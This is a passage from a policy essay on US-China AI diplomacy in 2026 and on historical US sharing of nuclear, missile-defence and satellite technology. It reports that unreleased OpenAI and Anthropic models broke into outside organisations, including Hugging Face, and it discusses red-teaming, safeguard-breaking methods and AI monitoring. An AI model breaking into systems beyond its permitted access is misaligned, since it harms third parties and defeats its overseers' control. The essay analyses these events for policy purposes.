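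According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export control. Bessent's department therefore tightened limits on China's access to compute while he was preparing to discuss AI safety with Beijing. He may have wanted to keep the two matters separate, or to have a concession to offer later. There is no public sign that anyone offered China a softer rule in return for a promise about AI.

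### Models and methods

Nothing comparable has happened with models. Anthropic included no Chinese institution in Project Glasswing, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, accept that such access might help China defend its networks, but want it off the agenda. They cite the analyst Paul Triolo's judgement that the idea is "politically radioactive" in the United States.

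Chinese developers gain access to American models anyway. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that Chinese researchers commonly use them through proxies abroad, and that the Chinese authorities tolerated this until they told users to remove Anthropic's models on security grounds. According to Fudan University, the White House's science office has accused mainly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American systems. Chinese developers can also download the weaker models that American companies publish. Washington has received nothing in return for any of this, and it has treated the proxy use and distillation as something to stop.

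The two governments are moving further apart on models. MacCarthy describes American agencies and congressional committees as moving towards a ban on Chinese models in government and perhaps in business, and China as starting to require that its most capable models stay closed and go only to approved users. The two countries could still exchange models later, but a president who wanted that would first have to reverse much of this.

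Chips are easier to trade than frontier models because the buyer learns little about how to build such a model, and the United States can sell older chips while withholding the newest. It could also offer older models, but American companies have already released many of these for free, so China would give up little to get one.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-China talks on AI were held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest. Americans usually attribute this to mismatched delegations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese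 brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The Chinese delegation was somewhat more mixed on paper, since the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists China's science, industry and internet ministries as well as its diplomats. But if Singer is right about their purpose, China came to Geneva wanting a deal on technology and the United States refused to discuss one.

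Later in 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Some writers call the announcement an agreement.

President Trump took up the subject again in Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Neither announced an AI safety pact, despite claims that the two leaders signed one there. The official American account, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and promises on rare earths, but does not mention AI. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that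 the leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews. Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", meaning criminals and terrorists.

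Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He added that China wanted to discuss AI only because the United States was in the lead, and concluded that the United States had to keep that lead. On this view, trading away the lead in those talks would make no sense.

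The talks began on 20 September in New York, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Bessent called the meeting successful and said it had concentrated on trade and AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry described it as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". Using that mechanism may have been just convenient, since the same officials were meeting anyway. It also places AI safety in the same forum as tariffs, which suits a government that would like to link AI safety to export controls.

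Xi then came to Washington for a state visit. The White House's summary, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists three results on AI: a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, a further exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Judging by the passages in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese text is almost identical, except that it uses "AI" throughout instead of "Super Intelligence", Trump's term, which the White House had announced both countries would adopt. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

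In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out what the next round of talks should cover. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of the technology, and had agreed to warn each other directly about serious incidents. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week after the speech it was still unclear who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

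The presidents met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents this as Xi's own appeal. It reports no new agreement on AI and does not mention the exchange of experts due that month. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on guardrails, but Xinhua's account does not support this. On the same day, Trump told the assembled Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

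At the start of December 2026, the two countries had a named dialogue and an agreement in principle on an incident channel, but had not resolved their disputes over chips. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Ng quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who thought both sides would rather make progress on farm goods first because AI and chips were much harder.

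### How much should the talks cover?

American specialists who favour talking to China disagree about what the talks are for. Writing for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander want only an exchange of technical practice. Experts from both governments would meet regularly and compare how they test models for a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures in critical infrastructure. Neither side would adopt a safety measure because the other had done so. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel" action. The talks would not cover export controls or access to American models, and they would not be used to press China to stop publishing its models. MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly reject a trade in which China would restrict those models in return for better chips.

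Under their approach, neither government's conduct depends on the other's, so neither has to worry much about being cheated, and nobody needs inspectors. Each side tests its models because it would be foolish not to. But this works only for precautions that a country would want to take alone. Slowing down a race isn't one of them, because a country that slows alone falls behind. Bessent made this point on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

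The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts from that problem. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that unreleased models had hacked into outside organisations, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies later signed a letter asking the government to support international efforts to "pace" automated AI development. The Center wanted the question raised openly at the September talks. It thought Bessent's remark could mean that Chinese cooperation would change his answer, but admitted it could also mean that nothing would.

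The Center proposed five results for September:

- an emergency line for urgent safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on controlling AI;
- a statement by the two presidents about the risk of losing control of it.

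At the summit, the governments agreed on an incident channel and a further exchange, which roughly covers the first item and part of the third. The published results contain no definition, no commitment to publish and no mention of pacing.

The idea of a shared definition came from the Chinese side. In late August, a post by the state broadcaster CCTV asked the United States to separate real security threats from technological competition, and to prove first that any rules bound American companies. Many observers took the post as a statement of Beijing's conditions. The Center considers the second condition largely met, because the administration's secret framework already restricts American models and exempts Chinese open ones. The first condition is much harder to meet, because Washington has often defended its chip controls on security grounds, while Beijing regards them as an attempt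 to hold back Chinese development. A definition narrow enough for both governments to accept might leave out most of their disputes.

Singer, at Carnegie, takes a position between these two. He wants the US and Chinese governments to agree that the most extreme risks are real and that both have an interest in managing them, and then to work on how to test for those risks. He thinks 2026 is a better time for this than 2024, partly because China has begun to invest in its own safety research. But he rejects any trade of "chips for safety" and considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition unrealistic and undesirable.

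Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours tighter chip controls and safety agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes signing any agreement. The legal scholar Peter Salib proposes using trade pressure.

These people would give China very little. McGuire would accept limits on American AI, which is more than most would accept, but would not loosen any export controls. The Center for American Progress would share safety research and explicitly rules out sharing anything else. MacCarthy and Schonander would share testing methods. If Singer's account of Geneva is right, China wanted relief from the chip controls, which even the American advocates of cooperation refuse to discuss in this setting.

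### What sharing safety methods would give away

Safety methods are therefore the only kind of AI knowledge that serious people in the United States want to give China. Some of these methods are much more sensitive than others.

General advice on testing is fairly harmless to share. Singer gives the example of how to organise a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the problem before release. He would withhold the methods testers use to get models to reveal sensitive data, and the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. A test of whether a model can help someone create a pathogen needs realistic questions and correct answers, and a good set of these contains some of the instructions for making the pathogen. Anyone can use a proven method of breaking through a model's safeguards, perhaps against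 the American models that the testers were trying to protect. Singer also wants the companies involved in preparing the talks, so that officials do not give away trade secrets or classified information by accident.

Research on alignment, meaning methods for making a model do what people intend, is harder to judge. The Center for American Progress argues that better alignment and control are not a lasting competitive advantage, and that the United States might gain from publishing such work even if China published nothing. Americans would suffer too if a Chinese laboratory lost control of a powerful system. They also use Chinese models a great deal, so they would get some of the benefit if Chinese developers adopted American safety techniques. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers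 with many models.

The claim about competitive advantage is the weak point. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer, but it is also a better product and a more useful military tool. MacCarthy and Schonander themselves describe alignment as making models do what their users intend, and any company would pay for that. Publishing the best methods would probably narrow the American lead somewhat. Whether this is worth it depends on how likely a catastrophic accident in a Chinese laboratory is and how much the published methods would reduce that risk.

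A different difficulty is that accounts of real incidents can reveal sensitive information. The Center suggested opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Helen Toner, the head of a Georgetown University research centre and a former OpenAI board member, called that attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. A candid briefing might persuade Chinese officials more than any general warning, but it could also reveal what an unreleased American model can do and how OpenAI monitors its systems, which would be useful to spies. Washington could leave out the details, but a vaguer account would convince fewer people.

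China may need less of this help than people in the American debate assume. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has said that its results resembled his company's. Scientists from both countries also compare ideas without their governments, for instance in the International Dialogues on AI Safety that Werbach describes. Because China already has much of the general knowledge, the United States would give up less in an official exchange, but it could also ask for less in return.

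So far the US government has promised such an exchange with China but has not publicly shown that one took place. In his November speech, Bessent described what both sides expected to do. No published readout describes a test, a research result or an incident report that American officials gave to Chinese officials. Even if they did compare testing practices that month, China would have received less than Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff can test an American model themselves before its release.

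## Has the United States ever shared a decisive technology with allies or rivals?

The United States has shared one decisive military technology with an ally before that ally could build it alone. It worked with Britain on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, then cut Britain off for more than a decade. It has never given a rival anything comparable. It proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and President Reagan offered to share missile defences with the Soviet Union in the 1980s, but neither offer led to an agreement. American governments have shared civilian reactors, safety devices and satellite services much more freely.

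### Britain and the bomb

British scientists concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible, and their report helped persuade Washington to take the idea seriously. By early 1943 the American project was far ahead, and the Americans had largely stopped sharing their findings with Britain. The State Department's *List of papers* on that year's conferences records that in February Churchill asked Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins to resume cooperation.

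Roosevelt and Churchill agreed on terms for atomic cooperation at Quebec on 19 August 1943. In Atomic Archive's text of the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties without each other's consent. Scientists working on the same problems would exchange information fully. For the design and operation of large plants, a joint committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would have to approve arrangements for exchange case by case. The deal therefore shared research more freely than the engineering a country needs to produce bombs in quantity.

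Britain contributed its scientists, and Churchill disclaimed any interest in the industrial uses of atomic energy beyond what the American president considered fair. In return, Washington accepted a British veto over American use of the bomb, a larger concession than any in its AI arrangements since 2025. Washington had a practical reason to agree. According to the agreement's preamble, pooling brains and resources would produce the bomb sooner, and building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources.

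Roosevelt and Churchill went further at Hyde Park in September 1944, when they agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it. According to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they also rejected a proposal to tell the world about the project as a step toward international control, and called for enquiries into the activities of the physicist Niels Bohr. But after Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and the Secretary of War had to ask the British for a photocopy.

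Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes the quarrel that followed. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then decided to build reactors to make plutonium and asked for help. Prime Minister Attlee argued that the British had given up atomic work at home for the joint project and were owed the information. Truman answered that "cooperation" covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it included plans for a plutonium plant. The American negotiators also worried that a plant in Britain would be vulnerable to attack.

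Another reason the Americans refused Britain was their offer to the Soviet Union. The United Nations Charter requires member states to register their treaties, and the Americans feared that publishing a new atomic agreement with Britain would damage the talks on international control.

Congress then wrote the refusal into law. US Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) allowed the exchange of information on industrial uses only once there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive ones, and it made no exception for Britain. The senators who wrote it did not know about the Quebec Agreement, which was still secret. According to the encyclopaedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the bill's sponsor, Brien McMahon, told Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." McMahon may have been exaggerating, since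 he was talking to the man he had offended. But the episode shows that a president's secret promise offers little assurance once Congress legislates on the same subject.

Britain's strongest bargaining asset was uranium ore. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and since Britain could not yet use its half, ore piled up there while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in late 1947, mainly to obtain this stockpile and ore from the Belgian Congo. The arrangement of January 1948 gave it most of the uranium and replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's veto. Britain got little in return. The two countries agreed to exchange information in nine areas, but Arneson admits that the Americans were more restrictive in practice than the British would have liked.

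In 1951 Congress passed *Public Law 235*, which permitted some communication of secret data to other countries under conditions that included a decision by the president and notice to the congressional committee on atomic energy. Britain tested an atomic bomb the following year and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite that October, which made the US government more eager to pool scientific effort with its allies.

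The main change came in the summer of 1958, when a new law let the United States share nuclear weapons data with nations that had already made "substantial progress" in the field. The House of Representatives had narrowed the administration's bill to add that condition (Lowry, 2018), and only Britain met it. Eisenhower signed the law on 2 July, and the two governments signed their agreement the next day. Its preamble, in the UK government's *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (1958), notes that both countries had made substantial progress. The law also permitted the sale of submarine reactors and their fuel, but American warheads in allied countries stayed in American custody unless there was a war.

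Britain regained access to American nuclear weapons information after it had built its own bomb, when it needed the information least. This made sense for Washington, because helping a nuclear power build better weapons doesn't create a new nuclear power. But it also rewarded Britain for building a bomb, which the Act of 1946 had tried to discourage. France also received help after it tested a bomb in 1960. From the 1970s, American officials secretly advised French weapons scientists, apparently in breach of American law for years.

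The nuclear arrangement with Britain has lasted. In September 2024 the two governments were amending it to run indefinitely instead of renewing it every ten years, although *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) notes that cooperation has fluctuated. American law still forbids exchanging secret atomic data with other nations until effective international safeguards exist, with listed exceptions (OpenJurist, *42 USC 2161*). For one set of those exceptions, the president must find that sharing poses no unreasonable risk and that the partner makes "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence (Justia, *2010 US Code*, 2010). An ally that wanted guaranteed access to frontier AI could ask for a similar law, but it would probably have to contribute something substantial, as Britain did.

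### The offer of international control

While Truman was refusing Attlee, his government was preparing to offer much more to the world, including the Soviet Union. A committee under Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked a board of advisers led by David Lilienthal to work out how to control atomic energy. The board's report of 16 March 1946 started from the fact that a country that can make reactor fuel is most of the way to making bombs. The board did not believe inspectors could police rival national industries whose owners had a strong incentive to cheat.

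The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could carry out safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and comparable plants of their own. The United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages. The report acknowledged that this would end the American monopoly, which it described as temporary in any case.

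Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch put a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. He insisted that violators face guaranteed punishment and that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would wait until the system of control was working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban the bomb and require existing stocks to be destroyed within three months, before any system of control was set up. The veto would stay. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

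Historians disagree about whether Baruch's additions killed the plan. Stalin probably would have rejected even Lilienthal's version, because he was already building a bomb with the help of spies in the American project, and an authority with a Western majority would have owned mines and factories on Soviet soil. Truman went ahead with atomic tests in the Pacific during the negotiations, and the plan would have let the United States keep its monopoly for most of the transition while the Soviet Union opened itself to foreigners.

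The main obstacle was the order in which the two sides would act. Whoever moved first would be exposed if the other side stopped halfway, and neither government trusted the other enough to take that risk. The American offer was serious in that the United States would have lost its lead if the plan had been fully implemented. But it would have given up that lead only after everyone else had submitted to controls.

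### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1953 both superpowers had tested thermonuclear devices and other countries were learning to build reactors. In a speech to the United Nations that December, President Eisenhower proposed that governments with nuclear material contribute some of it to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. The programme became known as Atoms for Peace. (A recent proposal for AI hardware, Chips for Peace, borrows the name and some of the method.) Congress loosened the law in 1954, and over the following years the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries that promised to use them peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries keep such promises, opened in 1957.

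The United States had several motives. Eisenhower wanted to show that nuclear technology had peaceful uses, American companies wanted customers, and the Soviet Union would have willingly supplied anyone the United States refused. Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) describes how such competition helps buyers. Suppliers who fear losing a sale offer better equipment on looser terms, and a buyer who wants a bomb can play them off against each other.

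In the 1950s Canada agreed to build India a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked. In May 1974 it set off a nuclear explosion, which it called peaceful, using plutonium from that reactor. The explosion alarmed other countries. Those that exported nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export rules, and in 1978 Congress tightened the American rules.

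By then the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began to sign in 1968 but India never joined, had strengthened the bargain. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for it. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate on disarmament but set no deadline.

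This treaty is the nearest thing in American history to a working trade of technology for restraint, and Washington negotiated it with its main rival. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) uses it to argue that AI needs institutions designed for rivals as well as friends, rather than the coalition of democracies proposed by the head of Anthropic. The precedent supports broad membership, but it is weaker evidence that Washington would bind itself, because the treaty left the American arsenal intact and the inspected countries made the largest sacrifice. Ryan also notes that in 2001, after a decade of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention.

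Scholars disagree about how well the exchange has worked. *Supply to Deny* argues that recent research on how nuclear assistance encourages weapons programmes has overshadowed how supply strengthens efforts against them. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) is similarly reassuring about civilian programmes in general. A supplier can threaten to stop deliveries, and a country that depends on foreign fuel has something to lose by building a bomb. India's test shows the weakness of an arrangement in which the supplier delivers the important part before it has any way to check.

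### Who gives away the means to build a bomb?

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has studied the more dangerous transfers, which he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) counts a country as a recipient if another state helped it design or build nuclear weapons, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build plants that could make such material. He excludes ordinary reactors, training exchanges and missiles, and requires at least two sources for each case.

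He finds 12 recipients between 1945 and 2000. France helped five of them (Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan and Egypt), China and Pakistan helped three each, and Italy, West Germany and the Soviet Union helped one each. Some recipients had two suppliers. The United States is not among the suppliers. The Soviet Union supplied China with parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1958 to 1960.

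Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, explains this by who loses when another country gets the bomb. A powerful state, which he defines as one that could invade that country, loses the most because it can no longer attack or credibly threaten it. The powerful state may also be pulled into a crisis there, it has to devote diplomatic and intelligence effort to the problem, and its offers of military protection become less valuable to countries with their own arsenals. A state that could never have invaded has none of these losses, and may even gain if the new weapon constrains a stronger rival.

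He draws three predictions from the argument. States will be less willing to help a country the more power they have over it. They will be more willing if they share an enemy with it. States that depend on a superpower for protection will help less often, because the superpower will object. A superpower can send forces almost anywhere, so it has reason to oppose the spread of the bomb almost everywhere. France's help to Israel fits these predictions well. France could not project power over Israel, both countries regarded Nasser's Egypt as an enemy, and France was willing to defy the United States.

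Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), which summarises his findings, reports that economic motives mattered little in the data and that states that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to give others nuclear help.

The transfers seem to have had large effects. Kroenig estimated the yearly risk that a country without nuclear weapons would acquire them, using data on 156 countries and controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. Sensitive assistance raised that risk by 711%, making it about eight times as high. The increase was 338% among the 18 countries that actively pursued the bomb, and more than 1,200% when he compared recipients only with countries that closely resembled them.

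These figures are less exact than they look, because only nine countries acquired the bomb in the period and only three of those, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. The result held when he removed each of the three in turn, but one or two different decisions in Paris or Beijing would have changed the numbers a great deal. Most of the 12 recipients never built a bomb. The definition of sensitive assistance also leaves out India's reactor, although India used it to make the plutonium for its first explosion.

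The historian Wellerstein (2012) finds Kroenig's theory convincing for France and Israel, where archives are open, and doubtful for Pakistan. It isn't clear that one strategic logic guided the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A sum that means little to a government may be very attractive to the people who run its laboratories, and a model that treats each state as a single actor leaves this out. Wellerstein also points out that both superpowers sometimes helped allies towards the bomb. The Soviet Union gave China material help, and the United States essentially accepted that British participation in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, would lead to a British bomb. Kroenig's definition excludes the British case.

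The British case also suggests that states mind less when their friends acquire the bomb. Kroenig later tested that explanation against his own, and the British record partly supports both. Friendship made the sharing of 1943 and 1958 possible, but did not prevent the break of 1946, and no other friend received the same terms.

Gheorghe puts more weight on the market, arguing that suppliers mostly want market share and that nuclear weapons spread unless the great powers stop the suppliers. In this account, one dominant power can do this most easily. Two rivals find it harder, particularly when their relations are bad, and several great powers find it hardest. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers could hardly cooperate, and only two did in the rest of the Cold War, when the superpowers cooperated better. But the slowdown may simply reflect that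 the states that most wanted a bomb and could most easily build one did so first.

Kroenig's theory predicts that Washington will resist giving anyone the means to build frontier AI models if such models would let weaker countries hold off American power. It would predict less resistance to hosted access, which keeps those means in American hands. Gheorghe's theory predicts that American resistance will fail if China sells what the United States withholds. An agreement between the United States and China to restrain sales to third countries may therefore be easier to justify in Washington than an agreement to share with each other, and the Cold War superpowers managed something similar.

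### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

The most famous American offer to share technology with a rival concerned a system that did not exist. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, some of them based in space. Soviet leaders saw it as a threat because a country with good defences could strike first and then use them against whatever weapons its enemy had left.

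At his first summit with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985, Reagan offered to share missile defences with the Soviet Union and open American laboratories. In a letter the following July, he proposed that any country wanting to deploy such defences after 1991 would first have to offer a plan for sharing their benefits and abolishing ballistic missiles. In exchange, he wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons and Soviet acceptance of the American missile defence programme.

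At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the offer to share SDI seriously, since the Americans would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. American export controls on the Soviet bloc were strict at the time. Few of Reagan's officials appear to have believed in the offer either, and a later president could have dropped it. The two leaders came close to agreeing to eliminate their nuclear arsenals, but Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused.

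Reagan was probably sincere about sharing missile defense technology, but that made little difference because Gorbachev judged the promise by how Washington handled much less sensitive goods. A Chinese negotiator offered access to frontier AI could similarly ask why China still cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips. Reagan also gave up nothing by making the offer, because a working missile defense was at best many years away. A promise to share future AI systems would have the same weakness unless something of value changed hands early.

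### Help with nuclear safety

The United States has been more willing to help rivals keep their weapons under control. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could set one off without a code. That December a senior Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly in the hope that Moscow would copy it. The Americans wanted Soviet weapons to be as hard to misuse as their own, and knowing about the locks did not help Soviet engineers build better warheads.

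The United States gave far more help as the Soviet Union was collapsing. In late 1991 Congress set aside up to $400 million from the defence budget, under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The programme paid for safer transport and storage, and for destroying missiles. American and Russian weapons laboratories also worked together directly on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the weapons they had inherited. Russia let Americans visit some of its most secret sites, but grew less willing as its finances and its relations with Washington changed. Most of the work there ended by 2015.

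The United States gave other countries less help. China showed interest in American locks for nuclear weapons in the 1990s, but Washington did not provide them. After 2001, the United States reportedly spent about $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal, though Pakistan was wary of letting Americans near the weapons.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who also writes about Chinese AI, compares these decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He explains them by the complexity of the technology as well as political will. One side can share a simple safeguard by describing the idea, as McNaughton did, without revealing much. Sharing a complex safeguard requires knowledge that engineers learn through practice and teach by working side by side, so it depends on scientists who already know and trust each other. American and Russian laboratories built such relationships in the 1990s.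 American and Chinese laboratories had newer relationships, which ended after a spying scandal.

Washington helped in all these cases for fairly selfish reasons, since a stolen or accidentally launched Soviet weapon could have killed Americans. The same reasoning lies behind proposals to share AI safety methods with China. Ding's explanation suggests that a single exchange between officials would achieve little with the more difficult methods. Weapon locks were also easier to give away than alignment research, because a lock does not make the warhead better.

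### Satellites as a commercial precedent

In the early 1960s, only the United States could set up a worldwide system of communications satellites. It could have run the system through an American company and sold the service to other countries. Instead it invited them to become part-owners of an international body, Intelsat, which began work in 1964 with 11 founding members. The American company Comsat owned about 61% of Intelsat at first. After other members complained, an agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any one member's vote at 40%.

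Intelsat's members contributed money and agreed not to set up rival international systems that would do it serious economic harm. The United States got a single global network, built largely by American manufacturers. It also gained a success in its competition with the Soviet Union, which stayed out and founded its own organisation. The members got a share of the profits and a vote on how to run the system, but they did not necessarily learn how to build satellites or the rockets to launch them.

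The United States guarded its knowledge of satellite technology. A 1965 presidential directive limited the help it could give countries that wanted communications satellites outside Intelsat, the shared international system. When France and Germany asked the United States to launch their Symphonie satellite, it agreed on condition that they did not use it commercially. The condition helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane, which later took a large part of the launch business. Intelsat was popular, but it did not satisfy countries that wanted to make the technology themselves.

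The United States tried an ordinary commercial exchange with China. In 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American-made satellites. Satellite companies wanted cheaper launches, and China wanted customers. China accepted limits on the number and pricing of the launches, and American guards were to watch the satellites so that Chinese engineers could not study them.

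The guards could not prevent technical advice from leaking after a failed launch. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an Intelsat satellite crashed near the launch site, and Loral, the satellite's American maker, led a review of the crash. The review's findings reached the Chinese without a licence. Critics feared that advice on making a rocket more reliable would also help China improve its missiles.

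In 1998 Congress moved satellites back onto the list of controlled weapons. In a report published the following May, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused Loral and another company, Hughes, of helping to improve Chinese rockets, and accused China of stealing nuclear weapons designs. Scholars at Stanford University found serious errors in the report, but it had already had its political effect. Chinese launches of American satellites soon ended, as did most contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories.

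The satellite companies taught China about rockets without meaning to. They shared the information because they wanted their next launch to succeed and the insurers wanted an explanation. A programme of AI cooperation with China would give companies and researchers similar reasons to help China more than the rules allowed, and a single violation could end the programme.

### The pattern, and how AI differs

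The wartime deal with Britain is the only case here in which the United States shared a decisive technology while it was still ahead and the recipient could not yet build it, though Britain had helped start the project. When Washington shared nuclear technology with Britain again in 1958, and later with France, both countries already had the bomb. Its other successful transfers did not give the recipient a decisive capability. Countries that received reactors made promises about their use and usually accepted inspections, weapon locks made an existing arsenal safer, and Intelsat's members shared a satellite service. The United States kept its lead in all of these transfers. The 1946 plan was the only one that would have ended that lead by agreement with a rival, and it would have done so only in its last stage.

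On this record, allies can expect to use American AI and perhaps to own part of a joint system, while China can expect at most help with safety. But AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that could make the precedents misleading.

Private companies own frontier AI, whereas the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of all fissionable material in the country and nearly every plant that could produce it in quantity. Private citizens could not legally export the material, so none could lawfully leave the country without the government's permission. AI companies sell to foreigners unless officials intervene, so a good deal of sharing takes place without anyone in Washington deciding on it. The government also has less to offer in a negotiation because it doesn't own the models.

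Atoms for Peace relied on a safeguard that does not work for technology that is easy to copy. The Act told the Atomic Energy Commission to distribute nuclear material only in amounts too small for a bomb, and to recall it from anyone who misused it. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count fuel rods, but a supplier cannot ration or recall model weights, because any holder can copy them. Model weights also take less help to use. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working, according to Kroenig. Chips are more like nuclear material, since a supplier can count and ration them.

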